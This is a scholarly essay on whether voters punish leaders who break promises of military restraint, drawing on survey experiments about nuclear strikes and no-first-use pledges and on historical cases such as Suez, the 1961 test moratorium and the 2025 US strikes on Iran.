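Koch and Wells found that support for using nuclear weapons fell when respondents read about an explicit risk of retaliation, and also when they read vivid information about what the weapons do to a city. After a real nuclear strike, photographs of the dead would reach voters within hours. The 59 per cent who approved of destroying an Iranian city had seen only a death toll, and some of them might stop approving once they saw the photographs.

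### Whether the questions produce the answers

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery doubted that Americans care so little about foreign civilians. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated a key question from the Iranian survey and varied how they asked it. They concluded that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians and that most would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

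One of Carpenter and Montgomery's objections is that Sagan and Valentino made people choose between two dreadful courses of action. When Carpenter and Montgomery let people answer in their own words, most rejected both and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, according to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university. Many could not believe that anyone would consider attacking a city full of civilians, and some called the idea un-American.

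The size of *v* therefore depends on the alternative that voters have in mind. Voters may find a strike attractive if the alternative is a ground war that kills 20,000 soldiers, but repulsive if it is a negotiated peace. In Sagan and Valentino's study, support for the strike was lower when the alternative was a settlement. The objection has limits, though, because more than two-fifths of respondents who were offered a peaceful way out still preferred to bomb the city.

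Carpenter and Montgomery also asked Americans whether they agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. Over 80 per cent strongly or somewhat agreed, and those who did were less likely to approve of the strike. People familiar with the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, were also less likely to approve. These are only correlations. People who dislike bombing civilians may be more likely to learn the law, in which case teaching it to others would have less effect than the comparison suggests.

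The principle and the strike can both be popular. If 80 per cent of a public say that civilians should never be attacked and 59 per cent would approve of a president who had attacked them, at least 39 per cent must hold both views. The two figures come from different surveys with different questions, so the exact overlap is unknown. Still, many people seem to support a restraint as a general rule but accept a breach when their own country's soldiers are at risk.

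Changing the order of the questions gives better evidence that the law itself makes a difference. People were much less likely to agree to the strike on the city when Carpenter and Montgomery first asked them to think about law and ethics. This held regardless of what they knew about the law or whether they accepted the principle. In the torture experiments, a reminder of the law also lowered support, though only slightly.

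In *Breaking Bad?* (2020), Carpenter, Montgomery and Alexandria Nylen found that asking people to express a preference about war crimes worsened their understanding of what American law and ethics require in war. Respondents were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal if they had already considered the Iranian story. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase support for war crimes. This suggests that published polls can weaken the norms they are meant to measure, and that researchers who ask about such a strike may owe respondents an explanation of the law afterwards.

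The strongest version of the challenge is therefore that the Iranian survey presented a serious crime as one of two ordinary policies, left out the law that a real debate would include, and in most versions offered only a very costly ground war as the alternative. Respondents might reasonably have inferred that the strike was legal, because a president was considering it and a university was asking about it. If so, the 59 per cent would measure how people answer when an apparently respectable source treats mass killing as an option.

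Sagan and Valentino replied in a published debate, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (2020), that they had found the level of support deeply troubling and had already proposed research into ways to blunt these instincts. They had not argued that mass killing was acceptable or that opinion could not change. According to the debate's summary, both sides wanted to find out how to strengthen norms like noncombatant immunity.

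Raising the law before asking about the strike looks much like the remedy Sagan and Valentino had asked for, so the original result and Carpenter and Montgomery's can both be right. The disagreement is about which survey is more like a war. Carpenter calls her version the most neutral question possible, but asking about the law first also steers people, and an open question lets them avoid a dilemma that a president might have to face. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that support for protecting civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The order effects support his view, though perhaps not in the way he intended, because a norm that one earlier question can strengthen is not very deep.

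In a real war, voters would hear both cases. A president who wanted to strike would talk about the soldiers and insist that every other option had failed, while opponents would talk about the law and list the alternatives. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) similarly object that invented scenarios leave out the political stakes. They based their experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election, when Americans already had strong feelings about the man who was challenging the norm.

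A public promise could help opponents of a strike by giving them a short, familiar sentence to quote, without having to explain the Geneva Conventions. If Montgomery is right that "norms matter when they are invoked", quoting the promise might reduce support for the strike itself, as well as penalizing the leader for inconsistency. But an opposition party that also wants the strike would have no reason to quote it.

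### Whether officials follow the public

Surveys of citizens don't show whether leaders pay attention to public opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment that suggests they do. The participants were British members of parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States. Public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against an adversary that had none. It also affected whether they thought national leaders would order a strike.

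The evidence was weaker for retaliation. When North Korea had already launched a nuclear attack, public opinion influenced British government employees, but it had no statistically significant effect on American employees or members of parliament. Perhaps officials think the answer to a nuclear attack is obvious, or too grave for opinion polls, whereas with a first strike they might wonder what the country would tolerate. Whatever the reason, the pattern means that the public may have the most influence over a first strike, which a promise of restraint is supposed to rule out.

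Public influence on officials helps to keep the promise when voters oppose a first strike, but it works against the promise if a stalled war turns voters in favour of one.

The experiment also measured how seriously officials took an Indian threat to use nuclear weapons against Pakistan. All three groups found the threat more credible when Indian public opinion supported it. Judging a foreign government's words partly by whether its people favour the act is sensible if *v* matters as much as these surveys suggest. By the same reasoning, officials should doubt a promise of restraint from a country whose people want to use the weapon, but the experiment did not include such a promise.

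*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that used variations of Sagan and Valentino's Iran scenario to examine political identity, gender and how punitive people are. The experiments found no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war, and much depended on context and on the person. The article therefore warns against assuming that decision-makers will behave predictably or avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. When a leader has made a pledge, the views of that leader's supporters may matter more than the national average.

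### A broken nuclear threat, and a promise that nobody has tested

None of these studies includes a promise of restraint. One experiment combined nuclear weapons with a public commitment, but the commitment was a threat. The experiment tested Scott Sagan's 2000 argument about the American habit of hinting at nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks. Sagan feared a "commitment trap", in which a president who had hinted at this would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation for keeping commitments.

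The researchers showed 1,001 Americans a social media post by an imaginary President Smith. One version only announced intelligence that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. Another warned of an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, and a third explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the scenario, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons two days later, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith then ordered either a nuclear or a conventional response.

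When Smith responded conventionally, approval was about the same after the vague threat as after no threat (*p* = 0.627), but significantly lower after the explicit nuclear threat (*p* < 0.001). So people punished him for not carrying out the explicit threat, even though he had still retaliated.

In a follow-up, respondents thought a nuclear response only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. They seem to have understood both posts in much the same way but treated only the explicit one as binding.

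The null result for the vague threat comes from groups of only about 170 respondents for each combination of post and response. Comparing groups of that size would usually reveal a penalty as large as the 0.66 points that Bassan-Nygate and colleagues found across seven countries, but would often miss a penalty half that size. A small penalty for breaking a vague nuclear threat therefore remains possible.

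The trap also failed in that the threats did not make people prefer nuclear use. After the vague threat, people approved less of Smith when he used nuclear weapons than when he responded conventionally. Since the vague threat carried no visible penalty for inconsistency, this lower approval suggests that *v* was negative.

That seems to contradict the 59 per cent who would have approved of destroying an Iranian city. The alternatives to a nuclear strike probably explain the difference. Smith could strike North Korea with conventional weapons, and nothing in the story suggested that these would fail or that thousands more Americans would die. In the Iran scenario, the alternative was a ground war that would kill 20,000 soldiers. Press and colleagues had found that approval also depended on military advantage when much less was at stake.

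A nuclear response to the attack on Okinawa would also have been a first use, because North Korea had used only chemical weapons. The strikes on Syria and Iran would have been first uses too. These experiments therefore show how people judge first use when the president has not made a no-first-use pledge, a promise to use nuclear weapons only if another state uses them first. They don't test how people judge a president who makes that pledge and then breaks it, or one who keeps it and gives up a military advantage.

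Suppose a president promised never to use nuclear weapons first and then destroyed the Iranian city. If breaking the promise lowered approval by 12 points, as Levy and colleagues found for a broken promise not to fight, approval would fall from 59 to 47 per cent. The promise would then change which course was more popular only if approval for continuing the ground war lay between those two figures. If it were below 47 per cent, striking would still be more popular, and if it were above 59 per cent, restraint would have been more popular even without a promise.

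A firmer promise would widen that range to between 40 and 59 per cent, using the 19-point penalty estimated earlier for firm wording. If the 2021 replication is right and the penalty is zero, the range disappears and the pledge would have no effect through the penalty, though it might still work by reminding people of the norm. This calculation uses a penalty estimated from a scenario about sending troops, and voters could easily feel more strongly about a nuclear promise.

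The wording of a promise would probably matter, as the wording of Smith's threats did. China has promised since 1964 not to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. India's 2003 doctrine also rejects first use but keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. After an attack like the one on Okinawa, an Indian leader could order a nuclear strike and claim to have kept her word, while a Chinese leader could not. Voters who forgave President Smith for not carrying out a threat that was only hinted at might also forgive a leader who used an exception.

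Since 2010 the United States has made a narrower promise, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it. Few of Sagan and Valentino's respondents would have known about this, and even those who did could have thought the promise no longer applied, because Iran had broken its nuclear agreement in the scenario.

Public support for making a pledge doesn't show how voters would react if a leader broke it. *Voters Strongly Support a "No First Use" Nuclear Policy* (2019) comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for the policy, but even a neutral poll with the same result would measure opinion in peacetime. Many of the same voters could accept a first strike once American soldiers were dying, just as people who say civilians should never be attacked can approve of a president who attacks them.

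*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) studied how adversaries saw the no-first-use pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. Adversaries tended to believe a pledge only when relations were already fairly good or when the state that made it lacked the means to strike first. They seem to have considered *g*, what that state stood to gain by acting, and given little weight to whether its voters might punish a leader who broke her word.

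## What lets a leader break a promise without losing support

In most experiments so far, the president breaks a promise openly and completely, and gives no reason. A real leader would more likely explain herself, blame the rival, break the promise only in part, or try to hide it from the public. Researchers have tested these tactics mostly on leaders who abandon a threat, and the results do not always apply to leaders who break a promise of restraint.

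### Giving a reason

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz studied a president who threatened force, then backed down and cited new information. Levy and colleagues, who borrowed their wording, report that 39 per cent approved of this president, compared with 33 per cent for one who never entered the conflict. Unlike the 2014 experiment, this study doesn't show that voters reward a well-explained retreat, because the difference is not statistically significant. But a president who had a good reason for backing down did no worse than one who had made no threat.

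Levendusky and Horowitz also found that voters' opinion of the president's competence weighed heavily in their decision to punish. This may help explain why the same excuse did less for a broken promise of restraint in 2014, when it raised approval by 36 points after backing out but only 10 after backing in. Backing out had hurt the president's perceived competence far more than backing in, which had hardly affected it. If a good reason works mainly by restoring a leader's reputation for competence, it has much less to restore after backing in. Doubts about the president's word may be harder to remove, because a president who breaks a promise for an excellent reason has still shown a willingness to break one when the reason is good enough.

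Leaders may be able to reduce the penalty for backing down without giving voters new information. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which the leader who backed down from a threat was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Both Trump and Obama reduced the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats, who doubted Trump's credibility, accepted this justification from him.

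The phrase contains no evidence, and any leader can say it about any decision. If it reduces the penalty, experiments in which the president gives no reason, including the one that found a 12-point penalty for backing in, overstate how much support a leader would lose in practice. However, Trump had not yet taken office, so respondents had no foreign policy record to judge the claim by, and in a real crisis the opposition would dispute it.

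This result may not hold for a promise of restraint. A president who backs down can cite the national interest to justify staying out of a war, while one who backs in must use the same excuse to justify entering one. Doves may readily believe that staying out serves the national interest but doubt that going to war does. Hawks would find the case for war easier to believe, but many of them would have supported the war despite the promise, and the excuse helps the leader only if it persuades people who would otherwise have turned against her.

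A real case comes closer to backing in, where a leader promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. In 2013 Trump, then a private citizen, repeatedly urged Obama not to attack Syria. In April 2017, as president, he ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base after a chemical attack on civilians. Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald examined the reaction in a Washington Post article, *Trump's Supporters Don't Care about His Flip-Flops on Syria* (2017). But Trump had broken no formal promise, and his supporters may have stood by him out of loyalty, anger about the chemical attack or approval of the strike itself.

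Research on politicians who change their positions suggests that excuses also work outside military threats. Gooch (2022) writes that such politicians may lose support because the new position is further from what a voter wants, or because voters value consistency for its own sake. The first reason corresponds to *v*, the support a leader gains by acting, and the second to *a*, the inconsistency cost. Gooch notes that persuasive justifications can make up for the loss, but one of the two studies he cites for this is Levendusky and Horowitz's, so the evidence is only partly independent.

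### When the rival breaks its promise first

Reciprocity is the view that one side may drop a restraint once the other has violated it. A leader who appeals to it can say that her promise no longer applied, so she doesn't need to justify breaking a promise. If two countries each promise not to test a weapon as long as the other doesn't, and one of them tests it, the other can then test without breaking its promise. For voters who understood the promise as conditional, *a* is zero.

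The 2014 experiment could not test this. As Levy and colleagues point out, the president in their scenario made a promise that did not depend on anything the invader did, and addressed it to Americans at least as much as to the foreign government. The invader continued its attack, but it had never promised to stop.

International law lets a state abandon some promises, but not all, when the other side breaks them. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party to a two-country treaty allows the other to suspend or end it. The convention makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, so one army's torture of prisoners does not free its enemy to do the same.

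It is less clear whether voters draw the same line, but earlier experiments offer some hints. Wallace varied the circumstances, including whether the enemy tortured Americans, and found that information about the law reduced support for torture most where the pressure to use it was greatest. We would not expect this if people thought the enemy's crimes cancelled the rule. Press and colleagues reported that people feared setting a nuclear precedent, but that reason for restraint disappears once a rival has set one. Reciprocity is therefore probably a better excuse for breaking a limit on weapons than for mistreating people. Neither study measured approval of a leader who had promised restraint and then pointed to the rival's violation.

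### When the rival makes it easier to back down

A rival can also deliberately reduce the penalty. When a state has committed itself so publicly that it can hardly concede, its opponent has a reason to make conceding easier. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, identifies three ways to do this: a counterthreat, reassurance, and normative framing, which presents the dispute in terms of what is right. His experiments showed that these strategies can reduce both the public penalty for backing down and the perceived damage to reputation.

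Reassurance probably works by making the threatened action seem less necessary. If so, it would have the opposite effect on a leader who had promised restraint. As before, a leader loses *a* + *v* by backing out and *a* − *v* by backing in. Suppose that *a* is 12 points of approval and *v* is 10, and that a reassuring rival reduces *v* to zero:

| | Loss from backing out | Loss from backing in |
|---|---|---|
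| Before reassurance (*a* = 12, *v* = 10) | 22 | 2 |
| Reassurance makes acting less popular (*a* = 12, *v* = 0) | 12 | 12 |
| Reassurance makes inconsistency matter less (*a* = 6, *v* = 10) | 16 | −4 |

In the second row, reassurance makes it easier to abandon a threat and harder to abandon a promise of restraint. If reassurance instead made voters more tolerant of inconsistency, as in the third row, both breaches would become easier, and backing in would gain the leader 4 points.

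Quek tested only leaders who back down, and both explanations predict that they will lose less support. Either could also explain the smaller damage to reputation. The second row seems more likely for promises of restraint, because voters facing a reassuring rival have less reason to want the action and no obvious reason to forgive a leader who takes it anyway.

The effect of a counterthreat is harder to predict. It presumably helps a leader back down from a threat, because war now looks more dangerous. The same fear would help a leader keep a promise to stay out. But in Gottfried and Trager's experiment, the Russian leader's threat made Americans more eager to fight, and a threat with that effect makes it easier for a leader to break her promise.

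### An accusation that voters cannot check

An appeal to reciprocity is justified only if the rival has cheated, and voters can seldom tell whether it has. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. Few people outside the two governments could examine the evidence, and Russia's denial told voters little, because Russia would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true.

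Such an accusation can protect a leader even if it doesn't convince voters. The reasoning comes from *Justifying Dissent* (2023), whose examples are American liberals who oppose defunding the police and conservatives who support deporting illegal immigrants. When people cite a rationale for an unpopular opinion, listeners find it harder to infer that they hold extreme beliefs. Speakers then face less social punishment, and more people are willing to speak out. This effect is called "signal-jamming" in the study.

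The same could happen with a broken promise. Suppose that half of all leaders are sincere and would break a promise of restraint only if the rival had cheated. The other half are opportunists, who would break it in any case. Suppose also that rivals cheat 30 per cent of the time. A leader who breaks the promise without accusing anyone must be an opportunist, because a sincere leader would have had an accusation to make. If opportunists always make the accusation too, and voters cannot check it, the chance that an accuser who breaks the promise is sincere is

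(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.23

A 23 per cent chance that the leader is sincere is low, but better than none, and the accusation is easy to make. It works better against a rival that voters already distrust. If voters think the rival cheats 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 44 per cent.

Inspectors who could establish the truth would change this. In the 30 per cent example, voters would know that a leader whose accusation proved false was an opportunist. If the accusation proved true, there would be an even chance that she was sincere, and the rival's breach would give her a reason to act even if she was not. Reliable inspection therefore helps a leader whose accusation is true and removes the excuse of one whose accusation is false.

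An unproven accusation can also raise *v*. A voter who thinks there is an even chance that the rival is secretly building a banned weapon may want her own country to build one as a precaution, regardless of whether the leader is sincere. This effect may be the stronger one, because uncertainty about the rival creates support for the policy, whereas doubt about the leader's motives only reduces blame.

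The closest test involving a promise of restraint comes from the 2014 experiment, in which new information restored 10 of the 12 points that the president lost by backing in. But that information concerned American interests, and military experts agreed with the president's decision. It included no accusation that the invader had violated an agreement, and nobody in the story disputed the information. A contested accusation of cheating might therefore persuade fewer people. It might also restore more support, if it made people angry at the rival or convinced them that the promise had lapsed.

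### Doing only part of it

Leaders who abandon a threat often do something milder instead, such as imposing sanctions after threatening military force. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Backing up, not backing down*, argues that this substitution can reduce audience costs.

Substituting a different action for the promised one doesn't always remove the penalty. In one experiment, President Smith still lost support when he followed an explicit nuclear threat with a conventional strike. The experiment didn't test a case in which he failed to retaliate at all, so we can't tell from it how much support the conventional strike saved.

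The equivalent for a promise of restraint is a partial breach, such as sending advisers after promising to send no troops. Lin-Greenberg's result concerns threats, and it carries over only if voters judge a breach by its size. They might instead think that a promise is either kept or broken. Suppose that the inconsistency cost of a full breach is 12 points and that a half measure gives voters half of whatever they gain from the policy. The change in the leader's approval, compared with keeping the promise, would then be:

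| Public's view of acting | Full breach | Half breach, judged by size | Half breach, judged as a full breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour (*v* = 20) | +8 | +4 | −2 |
| Nearly indifferent (*v* = 2) | −10 | −5 | −11 |

If voters judge a breach by its size, a half measure halves the loss when they are nearly indifferent to the policy. If they count any breach in full, a half measure is worse in both rows than either keeping the promise or breaking it completely, because the leader takes the full penalty for half the benefit.

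Which of these applies probably depends on how the leader worded her promise. Trager and Vavreck found that leaders lose less support for abandoning vague threats than specific ones, so a vague promise of restraint should also leave more room for half measures. For example, "We will not be drawn into this war" arguably allows air strikes, while "no American soldier will enter the country" rules out sending even one military adviser.

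In September 2013, while proposing to punish the Syrian government for using chemical weapons, Obama said he would not put American boots on the ground in Syria. In October 2015 his administration announced that it would send fewer than 50 special operations troops there, and described their role as advice and assistance rather than combat. The troops were part of the campaign against the Islamic State, so his defenders could also say that his promise was about a different war. By December 2017, under Trump, the Pentagon put the number of American troops in Syria at about 2,000.

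Promises of restraint also differ from threats because a leader can break them in stages, as the growth of that deployment suggests. A president who threatens to invade but imposes sanctions instead has usually settled for less, whereas one who sends 50 soldiers after promising to send none can send another 50 a month later. If voters compare each step with the previous one rather than with the original promise, a series of small breaches could add up to a complete one without any single step provoking the full penalty.

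### Hiding the breach

Voters can only punish a breach they know about. Potter and Baum (2014), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, argue that democracies differ widely in how easily citizens learn of foreign policy failures. Electoral rules affect how many major parties a country has, and therefore the extent and depth of its opposition. Opposition parties have a reason to expose a leader's blunders, but they need mass media that reach the public. In their statistical tests, leaders of countries with both a strong opposition and far-reaching media had more success with their threats and met more favorable responses from other states to the conflicts they started. They conclude that democracy doesn't automatically make a leader's words credible.

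These results come from threats and conflicts between states, not from promises of restraint. They are also indirect, since they concern how other countries behaved, not whether voters punished anyone. Countries with several strong parties and a widely available press may also differ from others in other ways that affect their success in a crisis. Still, the argument should apply more strongly to promises of restraint, because breaking them can be easier to hide. A leader who promised not to build a weapon can build it in a closed laboratory, but one who publicly threatened to use force and then did nothing can't hide that the army stayed at home, even if she can hope that people forget the threat.

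Some promises of restraint are harder to break in secret. An invasion soon becomes public, and seismic stations can detect all but very small underground nuclear tests. Weapons research and production are much easier to conceal. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and went on to run a large secret programme to develop them. Its citizens had no opposition party or free press to tell them about it.

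Suppose that the public discovers a secret breach with probability *q*, and that voters then add a further penalty *h* because the leader deceived them. An open breach loses her *a* − *v*. A secret one loses her, on average,

*q* × (*a* − *v* + *h*)

If *a* − *v* is 10 points and *h* is 15, an open breach loses her 10 points and a discovered secret breach loses her 25. She does better to hide the breach if the chance of discovery, *q*, is below 40 per cent, and to act openly if it is above. If *q* is one in five, for example, a secret breach loses her 5 points on average, and if it is one in two, 12.5 points. A stronger opposition and press are likely to raise *q*, so they discourage secret breaches even if voters care no more about broken promises than voters elsewhere do.

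If *v* is larger than *a*, openly breaking the promise would gain the leader support, so she has no reason to hide it from her own voters, though she might still want to hide it from the rival. Secrecy is therefore most useful to her at home when the promise is popular, which is also when fear of punishment would otherwise be most likely to make her keep it.

Potter and Baum's argument also depends on the opposition being willing and free to expose the breach. A party that supports the secret programme may keep quiet, and one that learns of it in a confidential briefing may not be allowed to speak. The rival's intelligence service could publish what it knows, but voters could not check that accusation either, and it would come from a foreign government with an obvious interest in making it.

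## What happened to leaders who broke or kept such promises

A survey respondent can withdraw approval from an imaginary president in a few seconds, but a real voter gets one vote every few years and has to weigh a broken promise against prices, taxes and the other candidate. People may therefore hold the opinions that experiments record without ever voting a leader out over them. The historical record can help test this, but leaders who expect a severe penalty tend to avoid it, and those who break promises of restraint nearly always have a provocation to point to.

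### Empty threats in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched the crises since 1945 for leaders whose publics had punished them for not carrying out a threat. They found no clear case of a public that opposed using force but still punished its leader for threatening it and then backing down, which would have been the most convincing evidence. Where voters did punish a leader for backing down, they had usually wanted a hard line before he made the threat, so their anger at the bluff is hard to separate from their anger at the policy. They concluded that publics care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches the leader's words.

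Their clearest example is the Suez crisis. In October 1956, three months after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France gave it 12 hours to let their troops occupy positions along the canal. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days under American financial pressure. In September, 49 per cent of British respondents had opposed such an ultimatum and 34 per cent had supported it. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the situation. Eden resigned the following January because of ill health, and his party won a larger majority in 1959.

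The same polls suggest how voters might treat a leader who fights against their wishes. In the first days of November, 44 per cent thought the military action was wrong and 37 per cent right. By December, 49 per cent thought it had been right and 36 per cent wrong, even though it had failed. If opinion moves like this after a leader breaks a promise not to fight, the support gained by acting (*v*) rises just as voters come to judge the breach.

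Opinion can also turn against restraint while a leader is still practising it. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Jimmy Carter's administration at first rejected the use of force. His approval rose from 32 to 61 per cent in about a month. In late November, 70 per cent of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By April 1980, 51 per cent would have approved of a military strike in that case, even if the strike endangered the hostages. By June, after a failed rescue attempt, 74 per cent rated Carter's handling of the crisis negatively.

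Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter had failed to carry out his threats, but pollsters never asked about this. Only 8 per cent of voters said the hostages had been the main influence on their choice in 1980, when Carter lost to Ronald Reagan. If he had promised in November 1979 never to attack Iran, most voters might have welcomed the promise and then resented it by spring.

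Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion about threats in *Audience Costs* (2012). He examined a dozen great-power crises that ended without war, each involving at least one democracy, and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Slantchev replied in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012) that much of Trachtenberg's evidence was unpersuasive and that he had overlooked how much the theory had developed since Fearon. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (2012), were ambivalent about audience costs but doubted that case histories could settle the matter.

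Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders rarely make threats without leaving themselves a way out. They attribute this to prudence, but fear of voters would produce the same caution.

### Estimating the cost of backing down

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) used a structural model to estimate the penalty, as *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015) had. Its data were monthly records of 179 pairs of countries between 1993 and 2007. In the model, two countries choose each month between peace, a crisis-level act such as a threat, and a war-level act such as an attack. A country incurs an audience cost if it de-escalates a dispute while its opponent keeps up the pressure.

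One set of estimates covers 125 countries, and every estimate indicates a penalty for backing down. Democracies had larger penalties on average, and a free press was also associated with larger ones. The effects of these penalties were assessed for pairs of countries, with each pair counted twice, once from each side. In 78 per cent of these cases, a larger penalty made a country stand firm more often. In 81 per cent, it made the country start more disputes, because its government could expect the opponent to give way. Opponents became more cautious in response, and in about two-thirds of cases the overall effect was more peace.

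These results conflict with Snyder and Borghard's less than they appear to. The model covers any penalty for backing down, whatever the leader had said, so it includes the anger of voters who wanted to fight. Snyder and Borghard excluded that anger and looked for a penalty for inconsistency alone. Voters could well punish leaders for backing down mainly out of dislike for the policy, and that punishment would not enforce a promise of restraint.

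The model also does not cover promises of restraint, so a country that attacks after pledging peace incurs no audience cost in it. Its estimates are not in points of approval either, so we cannot compare them with the 12-point penalty from the 2014 experiment. The nearest hint is that democracies with long-standing rivals had penalties about as small as those of autocracies that have legal procedures for removing a leader, such as China. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give leaders more freedom when they face a rival. If that freedom covers broken promises too, voters will be least strict about promises of restraint made to rivals, and governments want such promises most often in dealings with rivals.

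### What politicians and rivals expect

Leaders might still keep their word because they expect voters to punish them for breaking it, even if voters would not. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) reports interviews with members of the British parliament in 2006. Of the 27 who read about a prime minister making an empty threat, 59 per cent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of the 20 who read about a prime minister staying out. The groups were tiny, but a gap this large is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

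The members were less sure that backing down was riskier for a democratic leader than for a dictator. When Tomz asked which was more likely to lose power after doing so, 46 per cent chose the democrat and 32 per cent the dictator. Some pointed out that a dictator depends on looking strong and has nobody to share the blame with.

As for rivals, the Americans surveyed by Takei and colleagues expected a foreign leader to lose support at home for making an empty threat. Hearing a threat also raised the share who thought an attack likely, by 22 percentage points when the hostile country was a democracy and by 24 when it was a dictatorship. This increase may not come from any expectation that voters would punish the leader for backing down, since people can also learn from a threat what a government wants.

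Real adversaries may pay less attention. Fearon used John F. Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis as an example of a leader tying his own hands, but Takei and colleagues cite historical evidence that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave little weight to American domestic politics. The evidence on broken promises of restraint has to come from individual cases, which are few and untidy.

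### Lincoln in 1861 and Wilson in 1917

Lincoln promised in his inaugural address not to invade the South, except as needed to hold federal property and collect import duties. Northerners could reasonably think that the attack on Fort Sumter had made the exception apply. He also broke the promise in stages. Union troops crossed the Potomac and occupied Alexandria, Virginia, on 24 May, two months before the battle at Manassas.

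There were no opinion polls, but the visible pressure was for invasion. From late June the *New York Tribune* ran the slogan "Forward to Richmond!", urging the army to take the Confederate capital. In October, less than three months after the defeat at Manassas, Ohio elected a pro-war governor by about 55,000 votes. The Democrats made large gains in the House of Representatives in 1862, but by then the war had killed tens of thousands and Lincoln had announced that he would free slaves in rebel territory. His case suggests that an attack by the other side can make breaking such a promise popular, but it doesn't show whether he would have been even more popular if he had never made the promise.

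Woodrow Wilson's promise to stay out of the First World War was weaker than people often assume. Levy and colleagues count his 1916 campaign as a public commitment that he later violated, but the slogan "He kept us out of war" described the past. Wilson won narrowly that November. Germany then resumed its submarine attacks, and on 1 March 1917 newspapers revealed that it had offered Mexico an alliance against the United States in the Zimmermann telegram. Congress declared war in April, by 82 votes to 6 in the Senate and 373 to 50 in the House.

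Some voters did object, but election results don't show how much they were reacting to Wilson's broken promise. In November 1917 the Socialist Morris Hillquit, who campaigned for peace, won about 22 per cent of the vote for mayor of New York, more than four times his party's share in 1913. A vote for Hillquit was a vote against the war, which many Socialists would have opposed whatever Wilson had said in 1916. In 1918 Wilson's Democrats lost both houses of Congress, but that result has even more explanations, including wartime price controls that angered wheat farmers and the usual midterm losses of a president's party.

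### The end of the nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They relied on public statements rather than a treaty. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December, President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to resume but would give notice first.

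On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with a large series of tests. It could cite France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, but the United States and Britain had not resumed. The Soviet government did not have to fear voters, and no honest poll recorded what its citizens thought. Foreign governments responded mildly. Leaders of 25 non-aligned states were meeting in Belgrade that day and did not single out the Soviet Union for condemnation.

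Kennedy ordered underground tests four days later and resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962. His approval in Gallup polls stayed above 70 per cent throughout those months. Protesters, including tens of thousands of American women who went on strike in November 1961, opposed testing by both sides rather than Kennedy's breaking of his promise.

The Soviet tests gave Kennedy a very good excuse to resume testing, but they were not the only reason he faced little public backlash. In July 1961, while the moratorium still held, Gallup found that Americans favoured resuming tests by about two to one. The Berlin crisis was worsening, and many people doubted that the Soviet Union was complying. Because *v* was already this high and Eisenhower's statement had loosened the American commitment, Kennedy had little inconsistency to answer for. His case fits the view that reciprocity removes the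 penalty, but it would look much the same if voters had never cared about the moratorium.

### Trump's promises and the strikes on Iran

Donald Trump's case has far better polling. In his victory speech on 6 November 2024 he said, "I'm not going to start a war. I'm going to stop wars." At his inauguration he said his government would measure its success partly by the wars it never entered. On 22 June 2025 the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites with aircraft and missiles, joining a war Israel had begun nine days earlier.

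Shortly before the strikes, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov found that 60 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the United States should stay out of the conflict. Immediately afterwards, a CNN poll found that 56 per cent of Americans disapproved of the strikes, but 82 per cent of Republicans approved. The questions differed, and a limited air strike is easier to support than the open-ended involvement that respondents to the earlier poll may have had in mind. Even so, a change this large among the president's supporters suggests that many followed his lead.

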